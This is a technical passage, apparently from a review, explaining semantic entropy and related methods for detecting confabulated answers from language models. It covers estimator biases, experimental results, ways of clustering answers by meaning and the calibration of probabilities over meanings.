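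These estimators often compute cluster probabilities from length-normalised string scores, which aren't true probabilities. In the earlier example, length normalisation gave "Paris" 0.67 and the full sentence 0.82, so the cluster for that one meaning would total 1.49. It would then contribute a negative amount to the entropy, −1.49 × ln 1.49 = −0.59. Farquhar and colleagues prevent this by dividing each cluster's score by the total over all clusters.

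Dividing by the total doesn't recover the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer with probability 0.88. Otherwise it gives a different answer of 20 tokens, whose first token has probability 0.12 and whose other tokens are certain. Length normalisation raises the long answer's value to 0.90 and leaves the short one's at 0.88. Dividing by the total then gives each answer a probability of about 0.5, so the estimated entropy is 0.69, while the true value is 0.37. Counting samples avoids this problem, because the long answer would appear only about 12% of the time.

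Aichberger and colleagues found that a mixed formula ranked answers better. They divided the weights by their total, S, but left the probabilities inside the logarithm unchanged, which adds −ln S to the entropy. Without length normalisation, S is the share of the model's probability that the sampled strings cover, so the score rises when the sample covers less of it. The score is no longer an entropy, but it may predict wrong answers better.

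### Meanings missing from the sample

Even the corrected estimators underestimate entropy on average when the sample is small. In the worked example, there is a 35% chance that all ten answers name Paris, which makes the estimated entropy 0. Small samples easily miss unlikely meanings, which can contribute much of the entropy. London has a probability of only 0.1 but contributes 0.23 of the total entropy of 0.33.

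Statisticians have long known about this bias. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation, which is that entropy computed from counts is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n), where r is the number of possible outcomes and n is the sample size. For two meanings and ten answers, the approximation gives 0.05, compared with the exact shortfall of 0.06 in the example. For six meanings and ten answers, it gives 0.25, so the underestimate tends to be larger for questions on which the model's answers vary most.

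One can add the estimated shortfall back. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025), a paper on biased entropy estimators, credits Miller with the first correction of this kind. Miller's correction would raise the estimate for the 7–2–1 split from 0.80 to 0.90. But r is unknown for free-form answers, and a user who counts only the clusters in the sample will often set it too low.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many meanings the model could produce, including those not yet seen. It compares estimates from as few as five samples with semantic entropy computed from 100 samples and the model's probabilities. Count-based semantic entropy was too low at the sample sizes researchers typically use. The proposed correction reduces this underestimate but can overshoot. In three cases, 100 samples contained only two meanings, and the rarer one happened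 to appear among the first ten. The estimator then greatly exaggerated the probability of unseen meanings. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another small-sample estimator, based on the total probability of the outcomes missing from the sample.

A bias that affects all questions similarly does little harm if the aim is only to rank them. It matters more for interpreting the entropy itself or comparing values based on different numbers of samples.

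### The experiments of 2023

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory, and about 8,000 from CoQA, where the prompt included the passage containing the answer. The 30-billion-parameter model correctly answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions.

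| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of length-normalised entropy over strings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of the number of clusters | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average number of clusters, right answers | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of clusters, wrong answers | 3.89 | 1.77 |

The paper's definition of AUROC is worded backwards, as the chance that, when one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one is rated more uncertain. Under that definition, 0.83 would mean that uncertainty scores were usually higher when the model was right. But the cluster counts show that the samples varied more on questions the model got wrong, so the figures make sense only under the usual definition, the probability that the incorrect answer has the higher score.

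Semantic entropy improved modestly on length-normalised entropy, by 0.026 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on CoQA before rounding. The difference on CoQA almost disappeared when the researchers required an exact match with the reference answer (0.675 for semantic entropy and 0.673 for length-normalised entropy), but exact matching is a poor rule for CoQA because it rejects many correct answers. The advantage over entropy on strings generally grew with model size and the number of samples.

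Counting clusters worked almost as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA but much worse on CoQA. On CoQA, the average number of clusters was below two even for wrong answers, so the count could not distinguish many levels of uncertainty. Semantic entropy also accounts for how probable each cluster is.

The difference in probability between the two most likely strings had an AUROC of only 0.54 with a 13-billion-parameter model on CoQA, barely better than chance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that "Thomas Edison" and "Edison" name the same person, while "Thomas" and "George" are different answers. The measure treats both pairs alike because it ignores whether the strings share a meaning.

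The 2023 figures probably understate how well the method could perform with these models. Farquhar and colleagues later reported in their blog post that token-handling bugs had made the original results much worse.

### Choosing the temperature

A sampling temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC on both sets of questions because it balanced accuracy against variety. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were meaningless strings of words from the passage, and DeBERTa-large could no longer cluster them reliably. Length-normalised entropy did better than semantic entropy on CoQA at this temperature.

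The best temperature for ranking answers may not give the best probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two one-token answers become 0.94 and 0.06, and the entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.22. Lowering the temperature this way can improve the ranking of answers while making the cluster shares too extreme to use as probabilities.

Other sampling settings have a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, but they considered only the 50 most likely tokens and used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. At each step, nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9. In the example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first tokens of "Paris" and "It's Paris" already reach 0.9 together. The software would never sample "London", so the count-based entropy would be 0.

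### The experiments of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested the revised method on newer models and longer answers. It is meant to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the model is asked the same question again. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, on one attempt and "KRAS G12D" on the next.

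The study covered six post-trained models: three versions of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct and one of Mistral Instruct. Each model answered questions from five data sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary math problems, for a total of 30 combinations of model and data set. The researchers used 400 test questions from each data set and asked for answers in a single complete sentence, without a supporting passage. GPT-3.5 clustered the answers, and GPT-4 judged whether each model's main answer matched the reference.

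| Method | Average AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, length-normalised | 0.691 |
| Trained probe | 0.687 |

The trained probe is a logistic regression that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer will be right. It has to be trained on questions with known answers, and it performed worse when the test questions came from a different data set. Semantic entropy needs no such training, and its average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. The count-based version performed similarly.

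The advantage over entropy on strings was about 0.10, compared with less than 0.03 in 2023. Longer answers may explain part of this, because a full sentence can be worded in many more ways than a short phrase. In one example, LLaMA 2 Chat gave several differently worded sentences that all placed refineries and power plants in the industrial sector of construction. Entropy over strings wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation, while semantic entropy did not. Asked about the function of the protein STARD10, the model described a different function each time, and both measures flagged the answer. The two studies also differ in their models, estimators and grading, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

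Farquhar and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because their AUROC covers all wrong answers, including mistakes that a model repeats consistently, which the method isn't suited to detect. They also infer that confabulations are a main category of error, because semantic entropy did better than a probe that can in principle detect other errors too. That evidence is indirect, since nobody labelled which wrong answers were confabulations. The probe may also have done poorly because it had only 400 training questions per data set.

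### Refusing uncertain questions

A system can use semantic entropy to decide which questions to refuse. Farquhar and colleagues measure the benefit with rejection accuracy, the accuracy on the questions left after the system refuses those with the highest entropy.

Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets six right. Sorted from lowest to highest semantic entropy, its answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. The table shows its accuracy as it refuses more of the uncertain questions.

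| Share of questions answered | Right answers | Rejection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 80% | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| 50% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 30% | 3 of 3 | 100% |

Refusing the two most uncertain questions removes two wrong answers and raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. Refusing five also improves accuracy, but it removes two right answers as well. If entropy were unrelated to correctness, accuracy would stay at about 60% on average however many questions the system refused.

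The area under the rejection accuracy curve, or AURAC, summarises the results at all cut-offs. In the example, averaging the accuracy over cut-offs of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% gives 0.81. In the 2024 study, semantic entropy had a higher average AURAC over the five data sets than the other methods.

Unlike AUROC, AURAC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A perfect ranking of the ten answers would give an AUROC of 1 but an AURAC of only 0.89, because four wrong answers remain when the system answers every question. A more accurate model could have a higher AURAC even with a worse measure of uncertainty. AURAC is therefore useful for comparing methods on the same model and questions, but less useful for comparing models.

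Refusing a fixed share of questions also requires a batch of questions to compare. A system that receives one question at a time needs an entropy threshold, and the right threshold depends on the model, the questions and how serious an error would be. With a calibrated confidence score, one could calculate the threshold from the seriousness of an error alone. Semantic entropy can be computed without labels, but choosing a threshold for it requires testing on questions with known answers.

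### The cost of repeated sampling

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, put the usual increase at five to ten times and see it as a major obstacle to practical use. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues estimate an increase of about ten times, including the comparisons between answers, though they consider five samples enough. Models that reason at length require more computation, since each sample needs a new chain of reasoning as well as a final answer.

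Clustering adds little computation when a small model does it. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the computation required by several methods on newer models. For Llama 3 8B on one set of questions, semantic entropy required only 6% more computation than plain entropy over sampled strings. P(True) required about 4% as much as semantic entropy. Reducing the computation used to compare answers would therefore make little difference, and a method that requires much less computation overall has to generate fewer or shorter answers.

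Kossen and colleagues trained a probe to predict semantic entropy without sampling repeatedly for each new question. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The researchers sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the count-based entropy and labelled it "high" or "low". They then trained a logistic regression to predict this label from a single hidden state. Training requires sampling but does not require the correct answers. The trained probe needs only one answer, or none if it uses the hidden state at the end of the question.

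The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and data. Some of the highest values arise because many of the life-sciences questions call for a yes or no answer. Such questions allow few different meanings, so a probe can do well just by recognising the question type.

A further test suggests that the probes' predictions track changes in semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues gave LLaMA 2 7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained with such passages.

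The researchers also compared these probes with ones trained directly on whether answers were right. The two types performed similarly on familiar kinds of questions, but the semantic entropy probes did better on new data sets for every model tested, with average gains of 0.022 to 0.105 in AUROC. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty may be easier to read from its hidden states than the correctness of its answers, which also depends on facts outside the model. The probes were still less reliable than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, but they require much less computation.

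### Steering the samples apart

Ordinary sampling wastes effort on repeated answers. In an example from Aichberger and colleagues, an OPT model answered that the Declaration of Independence was signed on July 4, 1776, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Five further samples all gave the same date, so semantic entropy would have been 0. The researchers' method, SDLG, produced five other dates.

SDLG starts with one answer and looks for a token to replace. It scores each possible replacement on three criteria: how much the original token matters to the meaning, how much the new token would change that meaning, and how likely the model is to produce the new token at that point. The method then inserts the best-scoring token, keeps the text before it, and has the model generate only the rest of the answer.

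Forcing a different word does not always change the answer's meaning. If the original answer is "Albert Einstein did" and SDLG replaces "Einstein" with "Schweitzer", an uncertain model might go on to credit Schweitzer with the theory of relativity, while a confident one might write "Albert Schweitzer didn't, but Albert Einstein did", which gives the original answer again.

Because SDLG is designed to produce alternative answers, counting its answers would exaggerate the probability of those alternatives. It therefore gives an alternative less weight when its inserted token was less likely. Deriving these weights requires a strong assumption about which token SDLG will replace, and Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that it needs further study.

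On CoQA, SDLG produced 74% more meaning clusters than ordinary sampling after ten answers. It used at least 15% less computation on TruthfulQA, 33% less on CoQA and 21% less on TriviaQA. For the 30-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and from 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA, but only from 0.767 to 0.768 on CoQA, so the extra meanings did little to separate right from wrong answers there. Using fewer samples would save more computation, since Aichberger and colleagues report that one additional answer from SDLG usually worked better than up to ten from other methods.

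### Later tests

Semantic entropy did much worse on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on hidden states. The average entropy was close to zero for both wrong answers (0.115) and right ones (0.060), so the samples usually agreed whether or not the answer was right. The paper attributes this to models learning the misconceptions from people and repeating them consistently.

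This result is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.864 that Aichberger and colleagues obtained on the same benchmark, but the two tests sampled answers differently. *The Confidence Manifold* used five samples, a temperature of 0.7, and nucleus sampling, all of which make disagreement among the answers less likely. Aichberger and colleagues used ten samples and chose the best of five temperatures for each data set.

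They also used an unusual rule for correctness, counting an answer as right only if its word overlap with a true reference exceeded its overlap with a false one by at least 0.5. Stock replies such as "I have no comment", which is among their examples of right answers, can easily pass this test and are also likely to recur across samples. That may have made right answers look unusually consistent. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among a model's answers, which fits the lower figure better.

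*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) extends the comparisons beyond short factual questions, testing eight measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, on a set of programming tasks called HumanEval. Answers can still be grouped by meaning, since two programs can do the same thing with very different code, but whether one sentence entails another is no longer the natural test.

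## Deciding when two answers mean the same

Semantic entropy and semantic confidence both depend on how the software groups the sampled answers. The same ten answers can give a confidence of 1.0 under one grouping and 0.5 under another. Both measures also assume that each answer belongs to exactly one group.

### Why the order of comparison matters

Answers can be grouped by meaning, with each answer in exactly one group, only if sameness of meaning is an equivalence relation. It must be reflexive (every answer matches itself), symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C).

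Logical entailment in both directions has all three properties. The clustering algorithm relies on transitivity when it compares a new answer with only the first member of each cluster. But the algorithm uses a classifier's predictions of entailment, which need not be transitive.

Suppose a model is asked when a company was founded and gives three answers: "in the early 1990s" (A), "around 1993" (B) and "in the mid-1990s" (C). A classifier could plausibly match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The clusters then depend on which answer comes first.

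| First answer | Clusters | Entropy | Semantic confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B together, C alone | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| B | all three together | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | B and C together, A alone | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Kuhn and colleagues' classifier sometimes matches answers that are not quite equivalent, so the grouping can depend on the order of the samples. That order is random, so part of the measured uncertainty can be due to chance. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this, but they inspected the output, usually found the matches clear-cut, and did not consider it a noticeable problem in practice.

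One could remove the dependence on order by joining all answers connected by a chain of matches. A and C would then always end up together, through B. But a single mistaken match could merge two large clusters. If ten answers divide evenly between two meanings, 25 pairs have different meanings. A classifier that wrongly matches each of these pairs with 5% probability, independently, would merge the two meanings 72% of the time.

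### How reliable the verdicts are

Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier, DeBERTa-large, by labelling 300 generated answers from each data set by hand. Its accuracy was 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, although the paper's appendix gives 95.3% for CoQA.

Small error rates add up because each question needs several comparisons. Checking ten answers that agree takes nine. If each comparison had an independent 7.3% chance of error, all nine would be right only 51% of the time. Mistakenly splitting off one answer would lower semantic confidence from 1.0 to 0.9 and raise the count-based entropy from 0 to 0.33. In practice, errors probably cluster on questions whose answers are hard to compare, so more questions would be free of errors than this calculation implies.

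An overall accuracy figure doesn't separate mistaken merges from mistaken splits, which have opposite effects on entropy. On CoQA, the answers to a question formed fewer than two clusters on average, so even a classifier that labeled every pair of answers equivalent might often be right.

The classifier is also less accurate when the answers make little sense. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5, and only 61% were right.

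Farquhar and colleagues used a general-purpose language model, GPT-3.5, to judge entailment between sentence-length answers. They gave it the question and two answers, and asked whether the first answer entails the second. GPT-3.5 had to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". They chose it because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters and worked well for detecting confabulations. This approach needs no classifier trained specifically for entailment, but the choice of model and the wording of the prompt can both change the clusters.

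### "1998" and "1 October 1998"

Some groupings are doubtful even when the entailment verdicts behind them are correct. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, for which the reference answer gave only the year. Some of LLaMA 2 Chat's sampled answers gave 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the model's answer as a confabulation.

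Suppose five of ten answers give the year and five give the full date. The two possible groupings produce very different results.

| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Entropy | Semantic confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Separated | 5 and 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

Separating them gives the highest entropy possible for two clusters, although no two of the ten answers contradict each other.

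The right grouping depends on the question. All ten answers agree on the year the service launched, but the five that give only "1998" don't answer a question about the exact date, and counting them as support for 1 October would overstate how often the model chose that day. A question that begins with "when" could call for either grouping. Farquhar and colleagues judge that the exact day was probably irrelevant in their example, and conclude that clustering requires context and judgement.

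Their method attaches the question to each answer, but the entailment test still compares everything the two answers claim. If the question asks only for the year, "The service launched in 1998" and "The service launched on 1 October 1998" give the same answer, but the first does not entail the second.

A looser rule would merge the two answers. For short claims from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues treated two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They returned to DeBERTa-large for these claims because it gave better results, and they loosened the rule because the model missed some matches.

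This rule is not transitive, even if every verdict is right. "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "15 November 1998", which contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, the algorithm puts all three answers in one cluster, and the disagreement about the date disappears.

### Degrees of similarity

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, divide these methods into two steps. The first compares the answers in pairs, and the second combines the comparisons into one uncertainty score. They point out that most research has focused on the second step.

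Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the second step by doing without separate groups. It uses the classifier's entailment probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts, so two answers can have a similarity of 0.5. As Hoche and colleagues explain, one version of the method computes

$$L = D - W, \qquad K = e^{-tL}, \qquad H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

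Here W is the matrix of similarities between answers, and D is a diagonal matrix of each answer's total similarity. The matrix K describes how heat would spread between the answers in time t if it flowed faster between similar ones. The numbers $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of K, scaled to sum to 1. They replace the cluster probabilities in semantic entropy.

For two answers with similarity w, the eigenvalues are in the ratio 1 to $e^{-2wt}$. The table shows the resulting entropy for two choices of t.

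| Similarity | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Count-based semantic entropy would be 0.69 if the two answers were in separate clusters and 0 if they were in the same one. A tiny change in the classifier's probability could therefore move it from one value to the other, while kernel language entropy changes gradually. But kernel language entropy requires choosing t, which determines how much a partial match reduces the uncertainty. It also doesn't form clusters, so the largest cluster's share can't be used as a confidence.

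The evidence on whether graded similarity helps is mixed. Hoche and colleagues tested 18 combinations of models and data sets, half of them with questions about images. Kernel language entropy had an average AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.610 for semantic entropy. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 20 combinations of older models and text questions. Kernel language entropy had an average AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.786 for semantic entropy, and did worse in 15 of the 20 cases.

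Semantic entropy was unusually weak in the first study, where its AUROC on TriviaQA averaged 0.577, compared with 0.767 to 0.791 in the second. Raveendran and colleagues asked for answers that were as brief as possible, which may have made them easier for an entailment classifier to match.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) keeps groups but lets an answer belong partly to several. "1998" could then belong partly to a group for 1 October and partly to one for 15 November. The paper's similarity measure combines entailment with the similarity of the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the texts.

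Li and Du also replace ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, whose order α controls how much rare meanings count:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_k p_k^\alpha$$

They apply Rényi entropy to eigenvalues, but cluster shares show the effect more simply. With α = 2, ten answers that split 7–2–1 have an entropy of 0.62, and a 5–5 split has 0.69. Ordinary entropy is higher for the 7–2–1 split, so using α = 2 reverses the order and makes it agree with semantic confidence. The user has to choose α, the number of groups, and how sharply to divide answers between them.

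### Using all the comparisons

A method can also keep separate groups but make them less sensitive to mistakes in comparing answers. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) uses a language model to compare every pair of answers and treats the results as partly random. The language model matches two answers with probability p if they have the same meaning, and with a lower probability q if they don't.

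Suppose ten answers divide evenly between two meanings, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. On average, each answer matches 3.6 of the four others in its own group and 0.5 of the five in the other group. The two groups are easy to tell apart even though one verdict in ten is wrong. Spectral clustering finds them from the eigenvectors of a matrix like L above, built from the yes-or-no verdicts. It uses all the comparisons at once, so the first answer has no special role.

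Liu proves that, if the number of groups is known, the estimated entropy approaches the entropy of a perfect grouping of the same answers as the number of answers, n, grows. With groups of similar size and fixed error rates, the difference between the two shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. This guarantee is for large samples, but semantic entropy typically uses about ten answers.

The proof also depends on the mistakes being random. A judge that always separates "1998" from "1 October 1998" does so for all 25 pairs in the earlier example, so more comparisons don't help.

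In practice, the number of groups is unknown, so the user has to set it or estimate it from the verdicts. Liu suggests using cross-validation to estimate it. If the software splits ten answers that all agree into two groups, the entropy will be at least 0.33 instead of 0.

### Grouping by embeddings

Raveendran and colleagues replace the entailment classifier with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists. They embed each answer together with the question and group embeddings that are close together. The clustering method, k-medoids, uses an actual answer as the centre of each group, which makes the groups easier to inspect. The network processes each answer once instead of comparing answers in pairs.

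This approach had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. It beat standard semantic entropy in 16, but its average was only slightly higher, at 0.791 compared with 0.786, and the difference was smaller than the paper's standard deviations in every combination. The results are stronger evidence that the classifier can be replaced than that replacing it improves accuracy.

The researchers also used questions with known answers to tune two settings for each model and data set. Standard semantic entropy needs no such tuning. One setting limits the average distance between answers and the centre of their group. The chosen limit averaged 0.11 for Falcon and 0.23 for LLaMA 2 Chat, so answers treated as having the same meaning could vary about twice as much for LLaMA 2 Chat as for Falcon.

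As the paper describes it, the method divides the answers into two or more groups unless their embeddings are practically identical. Ten answers that all name Paris in slightly different words would therefore have an entropy above zero. This is less likely with short answers, because more of them are word-for-word the same.

### Factual equivalence

Hoche and colleagues argue that the comparison step is the main weakness of all these methods. They tested common similarity measures on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. General-purpose embeddings scored different answers too high, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to a correct answer and a version of it with only the key fact changed. Entailment classifiers scored equivalent answers too low, averaging only 0.29 for pairs of correct answers with very different lengths and 0.27 for pairs made up of a full sentence and the bare name it contained.

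These averages suggest, but do not prove, that a measure fails. A similarity of 0.91 between contradictory answers would do no harm if matching answers reliably scored 0.98 and the threshold lay in between.

Hoche and colleagues propose comparing answers by factual equivalence, meaning that two answers state the same fact in reply to the question. By this standard, "1998" and "1 October 1998" are equivalent if the question asks for the year, but not if it asks for the exact date.

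They trained a network to recognise factual equivalence. It reads the question with one answer and produces an embedding, and the similarity s of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Each training example contains two correct answers to a question, a and b, and an incorrect answer to the same question, c. The training loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; s(a, c) - s(a, b) + 0.2\big)$$

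If the two correct answers have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and the incorrect answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the first correct one, the loss is 0.1. The loss falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.2. The incorrect answer is usually about the same topic and similarly worded, so the network has to detect the factual difference. When the researchers took the incorrect answers from other questions instead, the best AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.705.

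The training answers came from Llama 3.1 8B, and another language model labelled them as right or wrong. The researchers then tested the network on answers from six other models to questions from other data sets. The table shows the average AUROC over the 18 combinations.

| Method | Original comparison | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Count-based semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
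| Kernel language entropy | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Entropy from embedding similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |

Replacing the original comparison with the trained network raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.116. Switching from semantic entropy to kernel language entropy added 0.067 with the original comparison and only 0.030 with the trained network. This supports the argument that the comparison matters more than how the results are combined, although semantic entropy's low starting point probably enlarged the gain. The improvement also varied widely between datasets. AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.840 on TriviaQA but only from 0.637 to 0.666 on ADVQA, a set of questions about images.

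The trained network was also much faster, comparing 20 answers to a question in about 0.03 seconds instead of more than a second, not counting the time to generate them. When the network was trained without the question as input, the best average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742. The drop was small but appeared in all 18 combinations, which is further evidence that the right grouping depends on the question.

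Training for factual equivalence treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent, so the network would learn to match "12" with "15" if the question asked for a composite integer. What counts as the same fact also depends on the model that labels the training answers. If that model accepts both "1998" and "1 October 1998" when the question asks for the exact date, the network learns to match those too.

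Clusters also need a cut-off, which Hoche and colleagues set at a similarity of 0.5. Their measure is reflexive and symmetric, but with a cut-off, matches need not be transitive. Suppose the embeddings of answers A and B are 50 degrees apart, those of B and C are also 50 degrees apart, and those of A and C are 100 degrees apart. A matches B and B matches C, each with a similarity of 0.64, but A and C have a similarity of −0.17 and do not match.

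Training on correctness might also teach the network to recognise which answers are true instead of which ones match. If it placed right answers closer together than equally consistent wrong ones, AUROC would improve, but the clusters would no longer show how far the samples agree. Hoche and colleagues argue that this does not happen, because the network learns only from comparisons between answers. In their example, two sentences naming Paris as the capital of France have a similarity of 0.975, and two naming Madrid have 0.980. One easy question is weak evidence, and a stronger test would compare many sets of repeated wrong answers with equally consistent right ones.

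## Whether probabilities over meanings are calibrated

Most tests of semantic entropy report AUROC, which measures ranking, not calibration. These tests don't show whether an answer that appears in 80% of samples is right 80% of the time. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues point out that earlier research on semantic uncertainty focused on ranking and neglected calibration (*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, 2026).

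### Entropy and the chance of being right

Semantic entropy isn't a probability of being right, and no formula can turn it into one. The table compares three questions.

| Probabilities of the meanings | Semantic entropy | Semantic confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two meanings at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| One at 0.8 and four at 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| One at 0.9 and forty at 0.0025 | 0.69 | 0.9 |

Of the first two questions, the one with the more probable leading answer has the higher entropy, as with the 5–5 and 7–2–1 splits. The first and third questions have the same entropy, but if the probabilities are calibrated, their leading answers have a 50% and a 90% chance of being right, respectively. Any rule that converts entropy into a probability would have to give both answers the same probability. This is because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other meanings,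 which doesn't affect whether the leading one is right.

Neither measure can reveal an error that the model repeats. If a model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, its semantic entropy is 0 and its semantic confidence is 1. Both numbers depend only on the model's answers, so they would be the same if Sydney were the capital.

Calibration limits how often a model is confidently wrong, but does not show which confident answers are wrong. If a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with a semantic confidence of 0.95, about 50 of its leading answers will be wrong. If it is sampled repeatedly on any one of these questions, it will give its leading answer about 95% of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong.

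### Estimating the probability of a meaning

Kuhn and colleagues considered a Brier score over meanings intractable because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible way of saying the correct answer. They thought sampling could estimate entropy, however, because entropy is an average over the model's own output.

But the probability of a meaning is also an average over the model's output:

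$$p(c \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}[s \in c]\big]$$

Here s is a string sampled in reply to question x, and the term in brackets is 1 if s expresses the meaning c and 0 if it doesn't. The share of samples that express c is therefore an unbiased estimate of the probability of c. To compute it, we only need to decide whether each sampled string expresses c, without listing all the possible phrasings.

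So calculating a meaning's probability exactly is intractable, but estimating it from samples is not. For a meaning with a probability of 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty. This error inflates the Brier score by an average of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the meaning's probability and n is the number of samples. In this example, the excess is 0.021 with ten samples. One can estimate the excess from each meaning's share of the samples and subtract it. A right answer that never appears in the sample gets an estimate of 0, but fifty samples are unlikely to miss a meaning with a probability above 6%.

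A further problem is that semantic confidence tends to be too high, because it is the share of whichever cluster turns out largest. Suppose a model gives two meanings a probability of 0.5 each. Ten samples will often split 6–4 or 7–3 by chance, and the larger share is never below 0.5, so its average is above 0.5. The table shows the average largest share for three distributions.

| True probabilities | Ten samples | Fifty samples |
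|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Five meanings at 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The bias is negligible when one meaning is clearly the most probable and large when several have similar probabilities. It makes a calibrated model look overconfident. In the second row, the leading answer would be right half the time, but its average confidence would be 0.62 with ten samples. The bias can exaggerate overconfidence or hide some underconfidence, but it can't make a calibrated model look underconfident.

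### A definition that depends on the grouping

Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration over meanings with a collapsing function, B, which takes a question x and an answer string z and returns a class, B(x, z). For a question about the capital of France, it might return the same class for "Paris" and "It's Paris" and another for "London". The probability of a class is the total probability of its strings, and k* is the class with the highest total, q. The model is calibrated under B if

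$$P\big(B(x, Y) = k^* \mid q\big) = q \quad \text{for every } q$$

where Y is the reference answer. This is ordinary confidence calibration, applied to a classifier whose classes are groups of strings.

The definition allows B to group answers by properties other than meaning, such as their language or first letter. A model could therefore be calibrated about the language it will use while being badly miscalibrated about the facts. Semantic calibration is the special case in which B groups answers by meaning.

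In the experiments, the collapsing function has up to two stages. When answers are full sentences, a second language model, Qwen3 14B, extracts the core answer. For example, it puts dates in a standard format and shortens "Seattle, Washington" to "Seattle". For factual questions, the same model then judges whether two core answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. Numerical answers skip this stage because software can compare them directly.

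The function that groups answers by meaning also decides whether the most common answer matches the reference, so a lenient function tends to raise both confidence and measured accuracy. This accuracy is that of the most common answer, which a user who asks only once may not receive.

### How training could produce calibration

Pretraining only minimises log loss on text and does not score a model's probabilities over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain how those probabilities could still become calibrated. They start from the observation that a miscalibrated model could reduce its log loss with a simple adjustment.

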